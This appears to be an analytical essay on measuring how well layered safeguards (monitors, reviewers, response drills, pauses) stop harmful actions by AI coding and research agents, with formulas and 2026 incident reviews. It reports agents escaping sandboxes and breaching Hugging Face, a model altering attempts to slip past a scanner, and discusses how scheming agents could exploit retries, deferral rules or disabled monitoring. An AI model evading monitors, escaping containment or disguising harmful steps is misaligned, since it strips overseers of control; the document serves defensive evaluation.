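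*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads and found that they used AI to draft comments, understand changes and decide where to look. In its survey, developers said that AI review improved quality and speed but worried about relying on it too much. Those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. The most overloaded teams may have been the most likely to adopt the tools, so this doesn't show that the tools failed.

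Whether an AI assistant helps reviewers may also depend on how rare the bad cases are. In laboratory trials, people judged each case first and an AI then acted as a second reader. They did better than unaided when half the cases were bad, but worse when only a tenth were. Perhaps they learned to dismiss the AI's warnings, more of which are false when bad cases are rare. An assistant that looks helpful in a test on a balanced set of transcripts could therefore make reviewers' judgments worse in the real queue.

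To measure automation bias directly, evaluators can plant harmful cases that the assistant has wrongly labeled harmless and report h for those cases separately. Reviewers could also record their own verdict before they see the assistant's. This would show how often they change a correct verdict after seeing the assistant's, although it would lose some of the time the assistant saves.

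## Choosing a response and timing it

A reviewer's correct verdict prevents harm only once someone acts on it. The company has to decide what to do about the flagged action, the agent that took it and sometimes every other copy of that agent. It can also act on the flag without waiting for a verdict.

Suppose the invented company's monitor checked each action before it ran, and the company automatically blocked whatever the monitor flagged. Nobody would have to read the flag, judge it correctly or respond in time, so q, h and r would drop out of the formula. The company would stop c × d = 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of harmful actions instead of 58%. It would also block about 475 harmless actions a week.

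| Response | Effect on harm | Cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Prevents that action, but the agent may try again | The agent has to find another way to do the step |
| Resample: discard the output and ask the same agent for another | Replaces the output, possibly with another harmful one | A little computing time |
| Defer: have a trusted model or a person do the step | Prevents the harm if the substitute does the step safely | The trusted model may do it badly, or the person may take longer |
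| Alert a person | Prevents nothing until the person acts | A few minutes of the person's time |
| Pause the agent | Stops that agent's further actions while someone investigates | The agent's work waits |
| Shut the deployment down | Stops further actions by every copy of the agent | All the agents' work stops |

### Blocking an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a setting in which a classifier takes over these approvals and checks the riskier actions before they run. In a test on 10,000 real actions from staff sessions, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans.

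If each action independently had about a 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, a harmless task of 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false block. Ending the task at every block would make the agent useless for long jobs. Instead, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, so a false flag usually requires only one retry.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar setting. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions. All but 720 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the 720 and refused seven of them. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for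 all 720.

Keeping false blocks rare means missing more attacks. Anthropic's classifier first makes a quick decision, then reasons at more length about anything it would block. This second step cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases.

Letting the agent retry also gives a hostile agent more chances. Anthropic stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent made only harmful attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, it would succeed before the third refusal 43% of the time. With only the limit of 20, it would succeed 98% of the time. The 17% comes from agents that were overeager to finish a task, so a hostile agent's rate could be quite different. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's version doesn't protect against scheming, because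 a scheming model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its harm inside the restricted environment.

### Asking the agent for another output

With resampling, the agent starts again from the same point, with no record of the first output. Let a be the share of its outputs that are harmful, and suppose the monitor reads every output. If the company blocks every flagged output, a harmful one gets through with probability a(1 − d).

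Now suppose the company draws a second output after a flag, and blocks only if the monitor flags that one too. The monitor flags a share F of first outputs:

F = ad + (1 − a)f

Harm can get through on the first draw, with probability a(1 − d). It can also get through on the second, if the monitor flags the first output and then misses a harmful replacement. That has probability F × a(1 − d). Adding the two gives

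harm after one redraw = a(1 − d)(1 + F)

With d = 0.80 and f = 0.005, if an agent produces harmful outputs 1% of the time, a redraw raises the probability of harm per step only from 0.00200 to 0.00203. It also reduces the share of steps that end in a block from 1.3% to 0.02%, so the agent gets more work done.

If every output is harmful, the probability that one gets through rises from 0.20 to 0.36, because the redraw gives the agent a second chance to get past the monitor. A company that kept redrawing until an output passed would always end up letting a harmful one through. A control evaluation therefore has to test resampling against an agent that produces a harmful output on every draw.

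The formula assumes that the draws are independent, so that a flag on the first output gives no information about the second. This assumption is often wrong. An agent with a = 0.01 might produce harmful outputs at random, or it might produce them every time on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. In the second case, the probability of harm after one redraw is 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036, nearly double the 0.0020 from blocking. But if the second output only rewords the first, the monitor will probably flag it again and the redraw will add little harm.

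Retries are more dangerous if the agent knows that something blocked it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal model, after a scanner blocked its attempt, deliberately altered it to get past the scanner.

### Giving the step to someone else

Deferral resembles selective prediction, which machine-learning researchers have studied since around 1970. In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases where its answer is likely enough to be correct and leaves the rest. If leaving a case is a tenth as bad as answering it wrongly, the model should answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be correct.

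This ignores what happens to the cases the model declines to decide. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that looks for melanoma but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would take those cases is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They call their approach learning to defer, and show that selective prediction is the special case in which whoever takes over performs equally well on every case.

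Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when every mistake costs the same:

defer if P(substitute is right | this case) ≥ P(model is right | this case)

Deferring also takes up the substitute's time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes a fee for each expert, so the best choice is the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fee.

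For a flagged action, the comparison has to include the chance that the agent means harm. Suppose the invented company's agents botch 5% of honest steps, while its trusted model botches 20%. As before, 1.6% of flagged actions are harmful. If a botched step costs 1 unit and a harmful one costs H, deferring beats letting the agent carry on when

0.016 × H + 0.984 × 0.05 > 0.20

This holds if a harmful step is more than about nine times as bad as a botched one, which running malware surely is. But deferring all the flagged steps would prevent seven or eight harmful steps a week and cause about 71 extra botched ones. If the trusted model fell so far behind the agents that it botched 60% of the steps deferred to it, there would be about 260 extra botched steps a week.

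A person can be a better substitute than a model if the person has information the model lacks, and Mozannar and Sontag's method allows for this. In most of the cases Anthropic examined in which its classifier let a dangerous action through, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, a mistake the user would have recognised.

However, people who have to approve every step may barely check what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding human review after the classifier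 would have caught only six more commands, or 0.6% of the total.

The result is a strong reason not to assume that h = 0.90, the invented figure for a 12-minute audit, also applies to someone clicking through approvals. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and people might take more care with their own code than the testers did in a practice environment. Asking for approval less often may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan is also easier to think about than one command in a long series.

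The theory of deferral covers honest errors, and only part of it applies to deliberate harm. Mozannar and Sontag's guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, and that the past cases have known answers. An honest model usually makes more mistakes when it is unsure, so its confidence helps identify which cases to defer. A saboteur may do harm on the steps it understands best, and it can misreport its confidence. It might also learn which steps the company defers and act on others, changing the distribution that the deferral rule depends on.

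The company should still compare the agent with its substitute before deferring. It needs to estimate the probability of harm from attacks that a red team designed with the deferral rule in mind, not from the agent's confidence or its record of honest mistakes.

### Before the action or after it

A check before an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. If each check took two seconds, the invented company's 100,000 weekly actions would involve about 56 hours of waiting in total. A review afterwards can be slower and more thorough, and can consider everything the agent did next.

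Monitoring the whole task matters because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole task as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

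The delay before a review depends partly on whether it is measured from the action or from the end of the interaction. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. If an agent did something harmful five minutes into a three-hour interaction, the review could come nearly three and a half hours later. Faster reviews might eventually allow OpenAI to check actions before they run.

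After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

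Anthropic modified this classifier for use in training. Training reinforces whatever behavior earns a reward, so a badly designed block could teach the model to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the harmful action.

### A race against the damage

If the response comes after the action, the company has to finish four things before the damage is done: detect the action, wait for a reviewer to become free, complete the audit and stop the agent. For recognised harmful actions,

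r = P(detection + waiting + audit + stopping < time until damage)

Suppose the invented company's monitor takes five minutes to flag an action, an audit takes 12 and stopping the agent takes three. The company's four reviewers are busy 96.5% of the time. If they share one queue, the textbook formula gives an average wait of about 80 minutes, so the average time from action to stop is about 100 minutes. A fifth reviewer would cut the average wait to about five minutes and the total to about 25.

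| Time until the damage is done | Share of recognised harmful actions | Stopped by a 100-minute response? | Stopped by a 25-minute response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10% | No | No |
| 1 hour | 5% | No | Yes |
| 4 hours | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| A week or more | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| **Timely-response rate (r)** | | **0.85** | **0.90** |

Adding a fifth reviewer raises the catch probability from 58% to 62%. Four reviewers already get through all the flags by the end of the week, so checking only whether the flags are finished by then would miss this gain.

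The average wait is a simplification because some flags wait much longer than others. With the spread of waits that the textbook queue predicts, the company would be too late for about 7% of the actions that take four hours to do damage, but in time for about 42% of those that take an hour. The two errors almost cancel here, leaving r at 0.85, but they might not at another company. Evaluators should time the whole response in drills and compare the full range of response times with the range of times that actions take to do damage.

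The drills should include nights and weekends. If half the harmful actions happened when nobody was on duty, and their flags waited until the next working day, responders could prevent only the slowest kind of damage in that half. The overall r would fall to about 0.73 and the catch probability to 50%.

### What the company can't undo

A tenth of the harmful actions in the example do their damage within five minutes. Hiring more reviewers can't stop these, but an automatic block before the action could. If the company could tell in advance which types of action carry this risk, and blocked every flagged action of those types, it would stop 76% of these fast attacks instead of none. The overall catch probability would rise from 58% to 66%, and only false flags on these types of action would block honest work.

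Anthropic sorts actions similarly in Claude Code. The agent can edit files inside a project without a classifier check, because version control lets people review the changes later. Commands that could reach other systems go to the classifier first. The newer version has a rule that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside the company, even at the user's request, since nobody can recall data once an outsider has copied it.

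Reversibility also matters in judging how serious a missed action was. Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code). Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two settings and a model did the grading.

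Companies can also slow the damage down. Srivastava uses the term "exposure control" for limits on how much harm a single failure can do, and how fast and widely it can do it, before someone contains it. If an agent can delete at most 100 records an hour, it can delete only about 167 during a 100-minute response, instead of the whole database. If the invented company held outgoing files for two hours before sending them, it could usually stop a leak that would otherwise take five minutes.

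Even reversible damage has to be noticed before the company can undo it. Backups need to be out of the agent's reach and go back further than the time it takes to discover the problem. Otherwise, the company may have only altered versions to restore.

### Pausing unless someone can rule out harm

In August 2026, OpenAI set time limits for responding to activity flagged by its monitoring system. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it raises a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

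Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for the teams to pause "immediately" at that point. OpenAI's description is slightly weaker, and in both versions people have to carry out the pause. If each step took the full 30 minutes, the pause would come an hour after the system flagged the problem. At the invented company, that would be too late for both the five-minute and the one-hour attacks.

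The main benefit of such a rule comes when reviewers are overloaded. If agents normally carry on until someone finds a problem, a flag that nobody reads is a missed attack. If the company pauses them by default, an unread flag leads to a pause. A flagged harmful action then escapes only if someone reviews it and wrongly clears it, or if the pause comes too late:

catch probability = c × d × [1 − q(1 − h)] × r

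Here q is the share of flagged harmful actions that someone reviews before the deadline. When q = 1, the result is the same 58% as before.

The two policies give different catch probabilities in a surge like the earlier one, in which a new internal tool doubled the company's flags for a week. Reviewers who took the flags in order of arrival would read 500 of the 966. The catch probability would fall to 30% if agents carried on by default, but would be 61% if the company paused them by default, assuming the pauses came quickly enough to keep r at 0.85. That is slightly higher than in a normal week because reviewers would have fewer chances to clear a harmful action by mistake.

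This response would pause about 466 tasks, nearly all of them harmless. The four reviewers would again need about 27 weeks to clear the backlog, and managers would soon be under pressure to release the tasks unread. OpenAI limits this problem by applying its rule only to the highest-priority alerts. The ranking of alerts is then critical, because an alert for a real attack isn't subject to the same deadline if the system ranks it too low.

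The standard for dismissing a flag also matters. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. OpenAI's requirement that teams reach a conclusive answer should have a similar effect, because a reviewer who is unsure can't let the activity continue.

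Wider pauses disrupt much more work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and a significant number of its Astra workloads remained paused after that. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A company that shuts everything down after one alert could lose weeks of work because of a false alarm, so it makes sense to pause one agent first and widen the pause if an investigation finds that other copies may behave the same way.

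Before restarting, the company needs evidence that the problem won't recur. When OpenAI paused its long-running model, it added new safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but a company deciding whether to restart should grade such a miss by what the command could have done.

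## Combining the stages into one estimate

The catch probability is the product of the five stage rates, provided that evaluators measure each rate on the actions that passed the previous stage. But one team may well run a red team's attacks through the monitor, while another gives reviewers transcripts of old incidents and a third times the response to a staged alert. Multiplying their results as if they were independent is probably the most common mistake in this kind of estimate.

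### Rates from separate tests

Suppose the invented company measures its detection rate on difficult attacks and gets the true figure, 0.80. Its reviewers recognise 98% of old incidents, which are easier than new attacks because somebody has already noticed them once. Its responders are in time for 95% of staged alerts that nobody could mistake for false alarms. With coverage at 0.95, the company would report

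0.95 × 0.80 × 1 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.71

when its safeguards really stop 58%. Each of the rates is accurate for the cases behind it, but no set of attacks exists for which 71% is the right answer.

The product can be wrong even if every team uses the same attacks. It was too low in the earlier example with blatant and subtle attacks, because the monitor and the reviewers both did better on the blatant ones. It is too high if the reviewers do better on the kind of attack that the monitor often misses. In the table, kinds A and B are equally common, and the monitor flags all the attacks of kind A and 60% of those of kind B. The overall rates in both rows are 80% for the monitor and 75% for the reviewers.

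| | Recognised, kind A | Recognised, kind B | Product of the overall rates | Share actually flagged and recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers also find A easier | 100% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Reviewers find B easier | 50% | 100% | 60% | 55% |

The first row is the earlier example, with the blatant attacks as kind A. The second row could arise if kind A attacks left a faint pattern across thousands of log lines, which a program can find but a person with 12 minutes can't follow. Kind B attacks would then involve an excuse that a model wouldn't flag but a colleague would find odd.

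In general,

share flagged and recognised = d × h + covariance

where d and h are the overall rates on the full set. The covariance is positive if the monitor and the reviewers do well on the same attacks and negative if they do well on different ones. With two equally common kinds, it is the difference between the monitor's two rates times the difference between the reviewers' two rates, divided by four. Here that is 0.4 × 0.5 / 4, or five percentage points in either direction.

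Evaluators who know only the overall rates can use Fréchet bounds to work out how wrong the product could be. Suppose the invented company had tested every stage on every attack, including showing reviewers the attacks the monitor missed, and had got its usual rates. The stages would fail on 5%, 20%, 0%, 10% and 15% of attacks. If no attack defeated more than one stage, the failures would add up to 50%, and the company would stop the other half. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, they would all fall within the 20% of attacks that defeat the weakest stage, and the company would stop 80%. The product, 58%, lies between these limits.

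A later stage can also discard many of the attacks that an earlier one flagged. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August report, the filter in Anthropic's offline monitoring cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true positives. If a first stage flagged 90% of attacks and a second kept 40% of those, only 36% of attacks would still be flagged, so the first figure alone would overstate detection.

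thezvi worries mainly about whether those losses follow a pattern. If the filter keeps a random 40% of correct flags, an agent that takes ten flagged actions has a 99% chance of at least one flag reaching the next step. But if the filter always discards flags for one type of sabotage, an agent can repeat that type indefinitely.

### Two monitors that each miss 20%

When every stage in a chain has to work, overlapping failures are better than separate ones, because an attack that defeats two stages does no more damage than an attack that defeats one. Overlap is worse when one stage backs up another. If a company adds a second monitor and acts when either one flags an action, the second monitor helps only when it catches something the first misses.

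Suppose each monitor misses 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. This allows anything from 0%, if each monitor catches everything the other misses, to 20%, if they miss exactly the same actions. In the second case the company has paid for two monitors and has the protection of one.

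A range that wide is honest but not much use for planning. Engineers in the nuclear industry developed a way to narrow it in the 1970s, the beta-factor model. They were thinking of things like two identical pumps that stop together because the same flood reaches both. The model assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable both units, and that the rest are independent:

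P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.20 and β = 0.25, this gives 0.05 + 0.0225, or about 7%.

| Shared fraction (β) | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 0.23% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 0.52% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% | 2% |

Assuming independence understates the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the monitors get better. At β = 0.25, two mediocre monitors miss nearly twice as much as the independent calculation predicts, while two good ones miss 13 times as much. Adding more monitors of the same sort doesn't help much, because the 5% miss rate from shared causes remains however many there are. A third monitor with the same shared causes would lower the mediocre pair's joint miss rate from 7.3% to 5.3%, whereas three independent monitors would have a joint miss rate of 0.8%.

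For the invented company, a second monitor would raise the catch probability from 58% to 70% if the two monitors' misses were independent, and to 67% if β were 0.25. If the misses were identical, the probability would stay at 58%. All three figures assume that the company hires enough people to read the extra flags, since a second monitor could double the total number.

The company can estimate β by running both monitors on the same attacks and counting how many get past both. If 7 out of 100 did, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate would run from about 3% to 14%, which is compatible with both independence and a β above 0.5. Distinguishing a joint miss rate of 4% from one of 7% with any confidence takes several hundred attacks.

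### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most monitors are now language models, so the shared fraction depends partly on how much their errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

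When both models in a pair got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs agreed more often than chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

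Choosing monitors from two different developers may therefore provide less independence than it seems to. Sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and two on HELM. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their errors relative to human ratings were again correlated.

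These percentages can't be used as β because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor reading a harmful action can give only one wrong answer, that the action is harmless, so two monitors that both err on it will always agree. The company needs to know how often both err on the same action, which these percentages don't measure.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

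overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The full version also accounts for how confident the models are and which wrong answer they choose, but for plain yes-or-no verdicts it reduces to this comparison of right and wrong answers. A score of 0 means the models overlap no more than chance would produce. For the two monitors above, expected agreement on harmful actions is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both monitors miss the same 7.25% of these actions, they agree on 74.5% of them, and the overlap is 0.20. An overlap of 0.5 would put the joint miss rate at 12%.

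Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a company would normally use as a monitor.

They also tested nine models as judges of other models' written answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Kim and colleagues found similar inflation and recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers.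 That advice also applies when one classifier grades another.

It is unclear how far these results apply to monitoring. Both studies mostly used exam questions, their models are several generations old, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. I expect deliberate deception to increase the overlap, because an attack refined until it fools one capable model may well fool another, but neither study tested this.

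Anthropic's own checks rely on closely related models. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company describes two offline monitors, one using Claude Opus 4.6 to read agents' output and another using Claude Opus 4.8 to read their instructions as well. Opus 4.8 also reviews code changes. Each check covers something different, which helps, but multiplying their miss rates together would require evidence that three checks by two versions of Claude don't tend to miss the same things.

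Shared causes can also lie outside the models. According to the same passage, some agent activity goes unmonitored in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict, and there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these. If an agent disabled the monitoring, the overlap between the two monitors' judgements would no longer matter.

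### One setting that disabled two safeguards

A single setting intended for internal use left a gap in Anthropic's biology filters on its contractor platforms for 11 months and about 133 million exchanges. The setting switched off both blocking and logging. These look like separate safeguards, because blocking a dangerous request prevents the harm and logging it lets people find and investigate whoever made it. This case involved the risk of people misusing Claude rather than Claude misbehaving, but the probabilities of failure combine in the same way.

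About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A third safeguard, the vetting of contractors, was also weak there. The Next Web reports that outside vendors did the vetting, and that many of them couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have been hired.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking and later investigation each miss 20% of dangerous requests wherever they run, and that their misses are independent. The joint miss rate is then 4%. If 5% of dangerous requests come through a platform where neither runs, it becomes

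0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088

More than half of the misses now come from that one platform. Making both safeguards perfect everywhere else would still leave 5%. Testing the classifier more would not reveal the problem, because it was working.

Anthropic could investigate afterwards only because the setting hadn't affected the raw transcripts. It found no clearly concerning misuse, though Clubic mentions a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

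Anthropic still raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk from its models in February 2026 to low, from the very low rating in its report at the time. The Next Web notes that the report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Measuring the existing stages more precisely would not have fixed this, because a combined estimate covers only the routes that someone has thought to include. Anthropic concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely.

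In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the biological classifiers blocking anything. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but only learned about it through an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks. An evaluator who used 90 minutes as the response time would get a far better value of r than one who measured from when the misuse began.

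### How uncertain the product is

Even with the right cases and no hidden shared causes, each rate is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of tests. If a monitor flags 40 of 50 test attacks, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 66% to 90%. If the invented company's other rates were known exactly, the catch probability would be between 48% and 65%.

The other rates aren't known exactly. The table lists a plausible set of tests and the relative standard error of each rate, which is √((1 − p) / (np)) for a rate p measured on n cases.

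| Stage | Test result | Rate | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95 of 100 planted actions reached the monitor | 0.95 | 2.3% |
| Detection | 40 of 50 attacks flagged | 0.80 | 7.1% |
| Recognition | 45 of 50 flagged attacks recognised | 0.90 | 4.7% |
| Timely response | 17 of 20 drills finished in time | 0.85 | 9.4% |

When separately measured rates are multiplied, the squared relative error of the product is roughly the sum of their squared relative errors. The combined relative error here is 12.9%, which gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 73% for the catch probability. The product of the low ends of the four separate intervals, 29%, would be the wrong lower bound because all four rates are unlikely to be that low at once.

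Over half of the combined uncertainty comes from the 20 response drills. Running 80 drills would narrow the interval to about 47% to 70%, whereas doubling the number of attacks on the monitor would barely change it. Developers may be tempted to test more attacks instead of running more drills, because running another 1,000 transcripts through a monitor takes little effort and a drill takes up people's time.

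Claims that a safeguard is nearly perfect need many more tests. If a monitor's true miss rate is 1%, the probability that it catches every attack in n independent tests is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so a developer needs 299 tests without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that its monitor misses under 1% of attacks like those in the test. If it allows for one miss, it needs 473 tests. To claim a miss rate under 0.1% with the same confidence, it needs 2,995 tests without a miss.

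The monitor is also unlikely to pass unless its true miss rate is well below the claimed one. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 test attacks. If a developer finds a miss, fixes the monitor and repeats the same 299 attacks, a clean result does not count as a pass, because the fix may work only on those attacks.

The tests also have to be independent, and attacks in a test set often aren't. Suppose a red team writes 20 attacks and produces 15 versions of each, 300 in all. If the results within each group of 15 have a correlation of 0.5, the set gives about as much information as 38 independent attacks. Catching all 300 would then rule out only miss rates above about 8%.

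Multiplying miss rates is appealing partly because it requires fewer tests. A developer can support a claim that each of two monitors misses under 10% with 29 clean tests per monitor. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1% after 58 tests, whereas testing the pair directly would take 299. This reduction comes entirely from assuming that the monitors fail independently. With a β of 0.25, the joint miss rate would be 3%.

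### Following attacks from start to finish

The alternative is to plant harmless imitations of attacks where agents really work and follow each one until the company stops it or fails to. The fraction stopped is the estimate. If the invented company planted 100 and stopped 58, its catch probability would be 58%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%. This method requires no assumptions about how the stages depend on each other, because the count already reflects any dependence. Recording which stages each imitation reaches, and whether each stage succeeds, also gives a success rate for each stage, measured on the cases that reached it.

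Such a test can also reveal failures between stages, such as an alert sent to someone who has left the company. In Anthropic's case, one planted biology request on a contractor platform would have been enough to show that nothing blocked or recorded it.

Planting 100 attacks at two a week would take nearly a year. Because the test includes the response, nobody can intercept the escalations, so investigators would spend 272 hours on about 68 of them, at four hours each. Some escalations would also pause honest work. To support a claim that the whole chain misses under 1% of attacks, the company would have to stop 299 planted attacks in a row, which would take almost three years.

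It would probably have replaced the monitor long before then. Srivastava proposes that every piece of evidence should state which configuration it applies to, what it depends on and when it expires, so that a change invalidates only the results it affects. A new paging system would invalidate the results of the response drills. A new monitor would invalidate d, and h and r would also have to be measured again because reviewers would receive a different selection of attacks.

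A cheaper method, with most of the same benefit, is to pass cases from one test to the next. The company could run 1,000 attacks through the monitor automatically, give reviewers a random 100 of the ones it flagged, and hold response drills on a random 40 of the ones they recognised. Together with the coverage test above, this would give an interval of about 49% to 67%, as narrow as the one from planting 100 attacks and following them through every stage. Each stage would be tested on the kind of cases it would receive in practice, but the tests could still miss a forgotten platform or an alert that reaches no one.

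A small number of full tests can then check the product of the stage estimates. If the stages predict that the company will stop 58% of attacks and it stops only 20 of 50 planted ones, the interval of 26% to 55% excludes the prediction, and something between the stages must be going wrong. If it stops 25, the result is compatible with a true rate of 58%, but also with one of 40%.

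## Checking the estimate against incidents of 2026

A real incident tests a company's whole chain of safeguards without anyone having to plant an attack. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into systems they had no permission to use, and both companies have published enough about the timing and decisions to show which stages failed.

An evaluator can analyse an incident by checking, in order, whether each stage of the catch probability worked. The incident gives no evidence about the stages after the first one that failed. For example, if no monitor read the activity, the evaluator can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised it.

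A long incident can test the chain more than once, because each new action gives the company another chance to notice. As in a planned test, the answers depend on how the evaluator defines the harm.

### OpenAI's chances to stop the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the breach to 11–13 July, and the company had three chances to act before then.

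The first came more than six weeks before the breach. Agents got onto the internet by an unintended route on 26 May. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the response in early July did not know about the message board.

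On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders investigated and traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The first three stages had worked, but the staff misjudged the activity. Agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to behave like hackers, which may have made the activity look normal. A company that plants test cases for its reviewers should therefore include attacks that resemble the agent's assigned work.

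Responders had a third chance on 5 July, after the agents' activity had made an internal software service fail. This time they recognised a serious compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it without the weakness they had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again by another route. A drill that measured response time only until the service went offline would have counted this as a timely response, although it didn't prevent the breach.

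OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on this evaluation, so their coverage was zero. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

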